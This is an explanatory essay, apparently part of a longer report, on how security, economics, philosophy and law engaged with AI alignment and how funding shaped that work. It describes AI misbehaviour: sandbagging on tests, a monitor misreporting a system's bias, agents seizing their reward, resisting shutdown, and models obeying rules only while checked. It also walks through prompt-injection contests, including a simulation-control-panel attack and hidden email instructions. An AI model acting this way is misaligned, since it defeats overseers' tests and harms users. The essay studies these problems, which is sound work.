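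Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. They considered attackers who could see everything inside a model, only the probabilities it gave to each word, or only the text it produced. As is normal in security, they assumed that an attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Their attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90 percent of the time.

One of these defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search for new attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Repeating the request didn't stop one attack that presented the malicious task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over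 500 participants, who found 178 attacks that worked against this defence. They tested whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, so their results don't show how much a weak defence might slow down a casual attacker.

The study also helps explain why human attackers became valuable. A simple algorithm finds better attacks on image classifiers than any person can, but skilled people still regularly succeeded in attacking the language models of 2025 where algorithms had failed, much as they do in ordinary computer security.

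AI companies and governments began to pay for that skill on a large scale. Three weeks after the UK institute changed its name, it co-sponsored a month-long contest in attacking AI agents, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes as the largest public one at the time. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, for prizes totalling $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers repeatedly got every model to break its rules. In one scenario, participants got a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though it had explicit information that its user was 14 years old. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat.

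In a later contest, an attack usually counted only if the agent did something harmful and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email instructed an assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

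A few people had a disproportionate influence on these results. The most versatile attack was to tell the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Slight variations on it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and one participant wrote all 63 successful versions. Anyone could enter, so the number of participants is a poor estimate of how many security experts took part. The contests work much like bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* had suggested bounties specifically for alignment, but most of the flaws in these contests were more ordinary.

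### Where the analogy breaks down

Security engineers judge a breach against a policy, such as a rule about who may read a file. The contest organisers could write a policy for each scenario because they had invented the scenarios. Carlini doubted that alignment researchers could do the same, because no known formula equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. In the discussion of *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a reader compared this to fitting a car with a metal rod for which no safety standard exists. The lack of a standard doesn't make the rod weaker, but using it would be foolish. Likewise, a model might be safe without anyone being able to say so.

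The attacker is also harder to identify. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its reward. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the programmers would control the reward and could use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could earn more by taking control of the reward itself, without anyone breaking in or anything malfunctioning. A security engineer would recognise the unexamined assumption, but would normally look for an outsider with a reason to exploit it, whereas here the reason comes from the agent's design.

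Carlini also justified adversarial testing by arguing that if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't cause it either. This is persuasive about accidents but less so about a misaligned model, which would also be searching for opportunities and might search better than its testers.

Some alignment researchers think the comparison goes wrong earlier. They argue that training is not a contest with an opponent, because the process that shapes a model isn't trying to outwit anyone, and that an adversary exists only if training has already failed. Yudkowsky would reply that strong optimisation produces surprises whether or not anything is hostile, which is why Coral plays down the adversary in the first dialogue.

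A former fraud-prevention consultant who read the second dialogue questioned how much security is enough. Banks accept some fraud every year because it is a tiny part of their costs, so treating every flaw as dangerous may be the right approach for a programmer but not for an industry. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* is stricter, arguing that small improvements in transparency don't necessarily make an AI system more secure. Which standard applies depends on whether people could recover from a failure. A bank can refund a customer, but Yudkowsky was worried about systems so powerful that people couldn't try again after a failure.

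In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against testing models for safety in isolation, because harm usually depends on how people use a model's output. A phishing email can be an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page, and the model that writes the email has no access to the page. To refuse all phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defences against misuse to be outside the model, in tools such as email scanners. Since they believed any model can be misused, they wanted red-teamers to provide early warning of what attackers could do.

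Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection. They also made exceptions for content such as sexual images of children, which is harmful however it is used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

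The contests support both sides. Some attacks worked on many models, and Dziemian and colleagues concluded from this that developers need defences in the surrounding system, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But under the same conditions, attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, so training matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for a misaligned model, because a model that had learned to pursue an aim of its own would keep that aim in every setting. The damage it could do would still depend on what it had access to.

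### Alignment or product security?

Work on protecting weights and attacking models has continued for years and drawn in new people, but both are mostly product security. Whatever a company thinks about alignment, it has commercial reasons to guard an expensive model and protect its customers' accounts from theft. The 2025 contest covered four kinds of violation, and only one resembles misalignment. In that one, an agent adopts a harmful objective against its guidelines, but the objective comes from the attacker.

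*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes how research on AI safety and AI security developed somewhat separately, with some writers treating security as part of safety and others treating safety as part of security. The distinction between the two matters for judging these appeals because a company could hire hundreds of security engineers without adding anyone to alignment research.

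Attacks on models have one close connection to alignment. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the vulnerability of all current machine learning systems causes serious problems for existing alignment proposals. In reward hacking, for example, a language model learns to fool its reward model during RLHF, which puts it in the position of an attacker even though no person intended an attack. Research that began with images that fool classifiers could therefore help to align a model, even if the researchers only wanted to secure a product.

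Treating the model as an adversary has led to work on containing models that may be misaligned, and *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* names protection against rogue AI as one of three areas where information security is critical. Individual security professionals have also written for alignment researchers, including one with 20 years of experience who wrote *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*. A reader disagreed, pointing out that a proof that a program does its job correctly would also rule out many common security flaws. Such a proof would hold however clever the attacker was. But it needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has written one for an aligned model.

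## How did economists, philosophers and legal scholars respond?

People who sign contracts can't write down everything they want, a problem economists and legal scholars have worked on for decades. Specifying what an aligned model should do is a similar problem, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield taught law and economics at the University of Southern California.

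### Contracts with gaps

A complete contingent contract fixes an agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. It would align the agent perfectly with whoever is paying, but hardly anyone can write one. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 doesn't cover the case where a hurricane destroys the crop. People fail to foresee some events, find others too expensive to negotiate over, and leave out conditions that no court could check. Similarly, designers of reward functions overlook side effects, run out of engineering time, and want things that no known method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should look for the best incomplete reward.

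The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had already shown that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong incentives for those tasks draw effort away from the others. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if engineers can reward a self-driving car precisely for speed but only crudely for courtesy to other drivers, a weak reward for speed may work better.

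A more speculative idea came from Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which able workers reveal their ability by getting an education that less able workers would find harder to complete. A badly aligned system has more to lose from human correction than a well-aligned one, so a system's willingness to ask for human input might be evidence of alignment. Counting requests wouldn't be enough, because a strategic system could ask only when it had little to lose.

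*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* returned to the example of a robot that breaks a vase while moving boxes for its main argument. A human worker paid by the box will walk around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom add implied terms. A worker who breaks it might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that any robust solution to alignment would need outside norms of this kind. In their view, the system would need to work out what the people around it would expect, rather than rely on a fixed set of norms built in by designers, because the right action varies. For example, nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients.

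Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that an AI system comes into conflict with people once it has learned from a reward that differs from what people want. This was their reply to economists who might object that designers choose an AI system's goal, whereas employees arrive with interests of their own. But they were mainly offering economics to AI researchers and set economists no particular task. No grants or jobs came with the paper.

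### Game theory without many economists

Cooperative AI had far more support. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out its research agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), alongside a workshop that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They wanted research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Such research matters even if each system does what its owner intends, because two systems negotiating for their owners can still fail to reach a deal that both owners would have accepted.

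In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, funded with $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, went to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon under Vincent Conitzer, and the nonprofit added $3 million. The foundation tries to favour research that helps cooperation more than coercion, because a system that can commit itself to a fair agreement can also use that ability to make threats.

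The foundation also ran contests. In 2023 it paid for one in which AI agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and it counted 672 submissions from 117 teams. A second contest in 2024 drew 878, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025). Tilli, who worked for the foundation, acknowledged that it was too early to judge the long-term effects of its grants.

Interest has kept growing. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose its first 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants, and its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applicants for 14 places. In August 2026, 45 people attended the foundation's summer school in Toronto. Two months earlier, its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* had announced grants of up to $1 million per project, so the field now has backers beyond its first donor.

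The work on Cooperative AI is probably sustained, but economists have done little of it. Most of the 2026 fellows study computer science or machine learning, and none of their profiles lists a doctorate in economics. Most of the grants also went to computer scientists, several of whom specialise in game theory. Computer science departments have taught game theory for years, so Cooperative AI could recruit people who knew the mathematics without recruiting from economics.

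### Economists receive their own questions

Gillian Hadfield returned to the subject, this time for economists, with Andrew Koh, then an economist at MIT. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a handbook on the economics of transformative AI, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observed that economists had mostly studied AI as a tool of production, and asked what would happen when AI agents buy, sell and bargain. If AI shoppers make independent, random mistakes about what their owners want, the mistakes average out in a large market. If the shoppers all favour the same marketplace, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Most of the chapter's questions are about markets, and alignment makes them hard to answer.

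AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, posed questions about alignment directly. One began from a theorem that Gabriel Carroll published in 2015. It shows that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker can do, the contract with the best guaranteed result pays the worker a fixed share of the output. But the theorem assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, for example by sabotage. AISI asked what the best arrangement would be without that assumption, because nobody can safely assume this of an advanced AI system.

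AISI recommended Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper as further reading, seven years after it appeared. AISI also cited research by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. Both are well-known theorists of mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that produce a good result when people have private information and their own aims. Bergemann and Morris responded to the call and won one of the first Alignment Project grants. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes plans to study how AI systems adapt to users' preferences and how designers might influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers.

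In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (September 2026), Bergemann, Koh and Morris model an AI system whose aims, abilities and knowledge are all unknown. In most of their examples, the right action equals some fact about the world, θ. The human's payoff from an action a is −(a − θ)², which falls as a gets further from θ. The AI's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², which is highest when a = θ + b, where b is the AI's bias.

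One example deals with sandbagging, in which a capable system deliberately does badly on a test. The designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit. A strong system can pass for a weak one, but not the reverse.

- If stronger systems are less biased, the designer can give them more freedom. Weak, biased systems would like that freedom too but can't pass the test. The designer does as well as if the system's ability and bias were known.
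- If stronger systems are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them. They can avoid the restrictions by failing the test, so testing reveals nothing useful and the designer can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

In another example, about scalable oversight, a weak monitor knows the strong system's bias b but not θ, and has its own bias w. The monitor reports the strong system's bias as b̂, which selects a reward schedule that cancels a bias of that size. The strong system's favourite action then becomes θ + (b − b̂). An honest report produces a = θ, as the human wants, but the monitor prefers to report b − w because that leads to its own favourite action, θ + w.

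To prevent this, Bergemann and colleagues add rewards for two extreme actions, far outside θ's range of 0 to 1. They set these rewards so that the strong system takes an extreme action only when its preferred action falls outside the normal range. This never happens after an honest report, but it happens for some values of θ after a false one, and the monitor then loses more than it could gain by lying. Honesty is therefore the monitor's best choice, as long as its bias is below a known limit.

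The proof is neat, but its threat depends on leaving a very harmful action available. With a powerful AI system, that action might be the disaster the designer wanted to avoid. AISI raised the same difficulty about Carroll's theorem. Bergemann and colleagues say their examples are deliberately oversimplified and hope they will lead to empirical work. They defend treating AI systems as having preferences by pointing out that an auctioneer can raise money without knowing how bidders' brains work.

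Other theorists have asked similar questions. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang studied when to delegate a medical decision to an AI that may be completely aligned or completely misaligned. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that, under some conditions, delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating particular kinds of decision can still make sense when the AI is moderately misaligned, if it knows enough more than the person does.

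### A list without takers

The main appeal to philosophers was a 2019 forum post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long written about decision theory. Dai suspected that philosophers stayed away because they didn't know which problems needed them. The post, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, listed problems that had come up in Dai's own thinking, including how an AI should combine its users' preferences, how much anyone should care about a universe capable of far more computation than ours, and what counts as correct philosophical reasoning and how a designer could specify it.

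Dai's list contained little explanation and offered no money, contact or first task. In the discussion below it, alignment researchers agreed on little about what they wanted. One reader posted a list with almost no overlap, asking philosophers to clarify what goal-directed behaviour is and to make the case that AI is dangerous more rigorously. Another thought that philosophers had already reached unsatisfying conclusions on many of Dai's questions, so anyone sent to work on them would come back frustrated.

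Six years later, Dai had heard from a few philosophers who found the list helpful, but he knew of no concrete follow-up. Elliott Thornley, by then a philosopher working full-time on AI safety, had seriously considered working on Dai's questions but chose others. He thought that answering one might take a book, and that other philosophers would probably reject the answer because they start from different intuitions. Derek Parfit, for example, had spent decades trying to settle the foundations of ethics and convinced very few colleagues. Thornley also saw little demand for such work among AI researchers.

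Dai thought the difficulty of these problems was a reason to slow AI development. Thornley thought this would follow only if solving them before advanced AI arrived would make the future much better, and was more optimistic about leaving them until afterward. Thornley thought developers could probably build AI assistants that accept correction and then use them to make progress on philosophy. Dai considered this enormously risky because people might be unable to tell when an assistant's philosophy was wrong. The dispute affects what philosophers should work on now. On Thornley's view, they should work on getting AI systems to accept correction before they work on the older questions.

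### A fellowship and the shutdown button

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, hosted a dozen philosophers as fellows for seven months in 2023, according to its *AISN #28*. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. The fellows met prominent philosophers and alignment researchers from DeepMind, Berkeley and Cambridge.

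The philosophy fellows wrote quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports eighteen papers, on subjects including interpretability and whether advanced AI would tend to seek power. Some appeared in philosophy journals, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of the fellows, co-edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, both university philosophers, also posted their drafts on a forum that alignment researchers read. So the fellowship could produce work that reached them and also counted towards an academic career.

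Several fellows kept working on AI after the funding ended. Thornley changed field. Goldstein wrote with the philosopher Harvey Lederman about what it means for ChatGPT to want something, and Bergemann and colleagues cite that work in their defence of AI preferences. Robert Long co-founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might have interests. That is a good result for about twelve people, though Long's subject is closer to the ethics of AI than to alignment.

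Thornley's research on the shutdown problem shows what philosophers can do with tools they already have. The problem is to design an agent that switches off when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. MIRI's researchers had worked on it without finding a satisfactory solution. An agent that prefers running to being off has a reason to prevent the press, while one that prefers being off has a reason to cause it. Designers could try to make the agent exactly indifferent, but then even the smallest advantage to running or being off would give it a reason to interfere with the button.

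In October 2023 Thornley circulated three theorems that made the difficulty precise. They show that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give up something else they value to do so. One such condition is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

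Philosophers have long doubted that people meet this condition. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds $1,000 to its offer. If the person had been indifferent, the extra money would have made them prefer law. Thornley proposed building the same kind of gap into an AI agent, so that it has no preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. It would still have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, such as preferring to make five useful things rather than three. Given some further conditions, the agent would have no reason to give up anything to make someone press the shutdown button sooner or later.

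Many alignment researchers believed that an agent with such gaps would accept a series of trades that left it worse off. In an earlier paper from the fellowship, Thornley argued that no theorem proves this. The agent can avoid such trades by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

Thornley and several collaborators then trained simple agents in grid games. They reduced an agent's reward each time it repeated a run length, so it learned to vary the length at random while still doing well within each run. Research on side effects stalled in grid games, so success there is weak evidence about large models. But within about a year, a question about the axioms of preference had led to a training method that machine learning researchers could test, whereas none of Dai's questions came with a way to turn them into one.

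In 2025, FIG, a part-time research programme, offered philosophy projects for safe AI that took five to ten hours a week. Someone can try such a project without leaving a doctorate or a job, but it is unlikely to support anyone for long.

### AI that obeys the law

Legal scholars answered Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's question about where a machine should find its implied terms by pointing to the law. Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, made this case first in a series of forum posts, *Law-Following AI*. O'Keefe thought that aligning AI with users' intentions would produce lawless AI by default, because such a system would break the law whenever its user wanted it to. O'Keefe also warned against relying on holding owners responsible for what their systems do.

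O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, developed the idea into an article of more than 70 pages in the *Fordham Law Review*. They consider AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, including commit fraud. They want designers to make such agents refuse to break the law even when the person in charge orders them to. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of a person. The article is openly an appeal, with the stated aim to "catalyze a field" of technical, legal and policy research.

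It also had the backing of an organisation, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where O'Keefe is director of research. LawAI held a three-day workshop in August 2025, attended by more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related subjects, according to its *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). The proceedings were not intended to record a consensus, and attendance is only a sign of early interest.

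Law-following AI soon drew criticism. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepted that law can give duties to something that isn't a full legal person, and found existing examples in Spanish law, but had more doubts about the engineering. In experiments, models have deceived people and ignored explicit prohibitions, so an agent might obey the law during tests and break it once nobody is checking. Law-following AI would then inherit the alignment problem, because lawyers can help decide what a system should do, but someone still has to make it do that reliably.

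In January 2026 a broader group of scholars gave the field a second name, legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* defines it as designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. This covers both obeying particular laws and using judges' methods for interpreting vague rules or filling gaps, which are useful for any written instruction to an AI system. The proposal is meant to supplement existing alignment methods, and it treats specifying good behaviour and getting a model to comply as related problems.

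Legal alignment has begun to reach other fields. Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University taught it at the Toronto summer school, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). Kolt also asked why increasingly powerful AI systems would comply with the law. People obey partly because courts can fine or imprison them, and it isn't clear that either punishment would work on software.

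### Has any of this changed AI systems?

| Appeal | What came with it | Who answered | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI, 2020–2021 | $15 million, then contests, schools and fellowships | Mostly computer scientists | Growing, with new funders |
| AISI's questions for economists, 2025 | Grants | Established theorists, including Bergemann and Morris | First paper in September |
| Dai's list for philosophers, 2019 | A list of questions | A few philosophers who called it helpful | No concrete follow-up known to Dai in 2025 |
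| Center for AI Safety fellowship, 2023 | Seven months of support | A dozen philosophers | Some former fellows still work on AI |
| Law-following AI, 2025 | An institute and a workshop | More than forty scholars at the workshop | Proceedings and a wider field of legal alignment |

There is little public evidence that any of this research has changed how a company trains its models. Thornley's training method comes closest to something a company could try, while Bergemann and colleagues' results would first need to be tested on real systems. Philosophers have probably had more influence as employees. Thornley knew of at least a few working on alignment at Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the call for social scientists, is a philosopher. But Dai thought company alignment teams had almost no professional philosophical oversight, and compared them to engineers building a fusion reactor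 with no physicists on staff.

Calling everything else a failure would be too strict. The long gap before AISI recommended *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* suggests that an economist's theorem may take years to become useful. Philosophers are often most useful when they show that an accepted argument doesn't work, which saves other people time but isn't visible in a finished system. But people make these appeals to get help with alignment, so papers that only other economists or philosophers read shouldn't count as full success, however long they keep appearing. A fair test is whether people outside the discipline use the results. Thornley's work on shutdown passes in a small way, because it led to experiments. The economists' work is too new to judge.

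Legal scholars can also succeed without persuading AI developers. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argued that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them any official power. A government could make this a condition of buying AI systems. Companies that wanted the contracts would then have to find a way to build law-following AI.

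## Does money attached to an appeal make the work last?

Bergemann and Morris took up alignment after AISI offered economists grants, while Dai's list for philosophers came without money, and Dai knew of no concrete follow-up. The comparison suggests that money matters, but it wasn't enough for MIRI, which struggled to hire mathematicians even after it had millions of dollars to pay them.

A grant can pay a university to release someone from teaching, and it can pay for students, equipment and computing. It can also help a researcher get permission to do the work, because a head of department who sees no point in a mathematician writing about AI may still be glad of the income.

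When the money runs out, some researchers go back to their old subject. Others never left it and had only described their existing work in the funder's vocabulary, which is known as relabelling. Those who continue usually need another funder. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes US biomedical laboratories that had a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) interrupted. When a laboratory had no other NIH grant, staff left universities, and their earnings fell 20 percent relative to those of staff whose funding continued. Laboratories with another NIH grant had no such losses. A psychologist whose only alignment funding is one short grant is in a similar position to the laboratories with a single NIH grant.

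### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers estimated how much it costs to change what scientists study. Myers used the NIH's targeted competitions, which set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. In most other NIH competitions, scientists propose their own topics.

Myers first measured how far each scientist would have to move, by comparing the text of the scientist's earlier papers with the text of the call. The similarity of two documents a and b is

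Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), with w(j, a) = λ(j, a) × √(1/f(j)).

The sum runs over all topics j, where f(j) is how common topic j is in general and λ(j, a) depends on how often it occurs in document a. Two papers that often mention the Zika virus therefore score as more alike than two that often mention cells.

Myers then looked at who applied. Scientists have to weigh the money on offer against the likely competition and the trouble of changing direction. If they enter competitions far from their current work only when the sums are large, their choices can be used to estimate how much money makes up for a given distance. Myers found that a fourfold increase in funding made up for one standard deviation of distance. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

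One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers gives the example of an economist who has just written about economies of scale in drug discovery. A close next project would be another paper on the advantages of size in drug research, and an average one would be about experience and alliances in the same industry. The fourfold increase only moves the economist from the close project to the average one, and alignment is much further from the economist's original work.

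Whether scientists applied also depended less on money than on how close their work was to the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the closest 1 percent had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers also examined whether winners did the work the NIH had asked for. Winners may be better scientists than losers, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. But the panels that score NIH proposals are separate from the institutes that pay for them, and the institutes' budgets differ, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of being funded. Myers used these differences to isolate the effect of the grant. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five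 years.

Funders of alignment research can probably pay less than these estimates suggest. Single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, and mathematicians and philosophers need nothing comparable. The scientists in the study could also apply for NIH money to pursue their own ideas, so a targeted competition had to be more attractive than that, and few philosophers have such a good alternative. But funders in every discipline also have to compensate people for leaving a subject they know well and are attached to.

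A Swedish study suggests that applying for a grant may do more to move scientists towards its topic than winning it. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) covers 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. Over the five years after a call, applicants' papers moved towards its topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than those of similar scientists who had not applied. Rejected applicants moved almost as far as applicants in general, and the difference between winners and rejected applicants was not significant.

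They think people develop ideas and meet collaborators while preparing a proposal, then find other money for the work. Applicants may also have been moving towards the topic already. This is less likely because the two groups' publications had followed similar trends before the calls, but those trends wouldn't have included work in progress.

The Swedish result conflicts with Myers's finding that winners moved further than losers for several years. The two studies covered different countries and fields, and measured similarity differently. Neither found the lasting difference between winners' and losers' research topics that a funder would hope to see if grants alone made work last.

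Funders may still be able to attract newcomers by asking for them. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared scientists who had received US government grants for clean energy with matched controls. The funded scientists moved further towards the topic of their grants. The shift was largest under ARPA-E, which explicitly aims to bring new scientists into clean energy research, and smaller under general calls from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Applying for a grant could explain some of the shift, as in Sweden, but the difference between programmes suggests that the wording and purpose of a call matter as well as the money.

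### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges the questions by discipline and invites readers to go straight to their own. Some subjects, such as debate, have much more detail than others, mostly because AISI's researchers or their collaborators had already worked on them.

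The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and applicants did not have to leave their jobs. It also promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon and private investment for commercial projects. The institute's alignment researchers offered to advise the recipients.

AISI's *How to apply* gave people six weeks to submit a first application, with a decision planned a week after the deadline. That favoured researchers who already had a suitable idea. A mathematician who first heard of alignment in August would have had little time to learn the open problems, find a collaborator and write a proposal.

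Even so, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. In February 2026, it announced 60 grants to projects in eight countries. AISI therefore funded at most 7.5 percent of applications. About one in eight reached the shortlist, and 59 percent of those received grants.

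The average grant is harder to work out. By February new backers had brought the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes over £27 million as the amount awarded in the first round, which would make the average about £450,000. But the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes that sum as the amount available, and the government still expected a second round at the time. If AISI kept some of it for that round, the average was lower. The total may also include computing credits.

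OpenAI's account fits the larger figure slightly better. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said its money would fund more of the projects that had already passed AISI's checks, without changing how AISI chose them. That implies at least some of the new money went to the first round.

On either figure, the grants were small by the standards of Myers's study, and some were also short. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects in the programme would each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. A year is enough time to write a paper, but training a doctoral student takes longer.

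AISI presented three of the 60 projects as illustrations, and they differ in how much the money had to draw people into alignment work. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant to develop an AI system that judges how trustworthy information is and has one component check another's hypotheses. Bengio had sat on the Alignment Project's advisory board from the start, so LawZero hardly counts as a recruit. Bergemann and Morris, who came from economics, are much better examples of researchers taking up the appeal.

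The third project is harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way of training neural networks that Silverstein had already developed with a colleague. Standard methods can produce good models, but developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions the training will reach. The new method's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards aligned solutions. Silverstein could have gone on studying the method without AISI's grant. The grant will have paid for existing work if the team only shows that the method trains models faster. But if the team finds out whether it can steer models away from misaligned solutions, the grant will have supported research on a question they might otherwise not have studied.

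AISI and the government said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. AISI later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Irving left AISI in 2026 to start a nonprofit and explained in *Reflections on AISI* that the move was for family reasons. His departure isn't evidence about why the second round did not open.

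The change of plan could matter a lot to people who narrowly missed a grant, because they had reason to expect another chance within months. In the Swedish data, the shift towards a call's topic was somewhat stronger among applicants who got past the first screening. The equivalent group in the Alignment Project is the 41 teams that AISI shortlisted and then turned down. They had spent time planning their projects with AISI's researchers, while most of the other unsuccessful applicants had only submitted an expression of interest. If those 41 teams publish as much on alignment by 2030 as the 60 that won grants, the call and the advice probably mattered more than the money.

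### Geoffrey Irving's two appeals

Irving helped make two appeals. He co-wrote the 2019 call for social scientists, which offered no money to outside researchers, and he was AISI's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project, which offered them funding. The Alignment Project got a much larger visible response, but money was far from the only difference.

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
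| Irving's employer | OpenAI | A government institute |
| Audience | Social scientists | Many disciplines, including computer science |
| Offer | Jobs at OpenAI, or collaboration | Grants, computing and advice |
| Work proposed | Experiments on human judges | Questions sorted by discipline |
| AI systems | Could not yet argue in ordinary language | Could argue, write code and act as agents |
| Known response | A few jobs and some research | Over 800 applications and 60 grants |

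AISI's audience was much larger and included machine learning researchers, who had been joining the field in growing numbers since 2023. Language models had also made many experiments cheaper, since people no longer had to play the debaters. By then, university departments and governments wanted to be involved in AI, so a researcher no longer needed an unusual interest in the future to work on it.

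Irving also had more experience by the second appeal, having led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind in the years between, according to Irving's *Why I joined AISI*. The second appeal could draw on what that work had shown about debate, including the obfuscated arguments that nobody knew about in 2019. Its advisory board included two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, and their presence may have reassured academics who were unsure whether alignment was a respectable subject.

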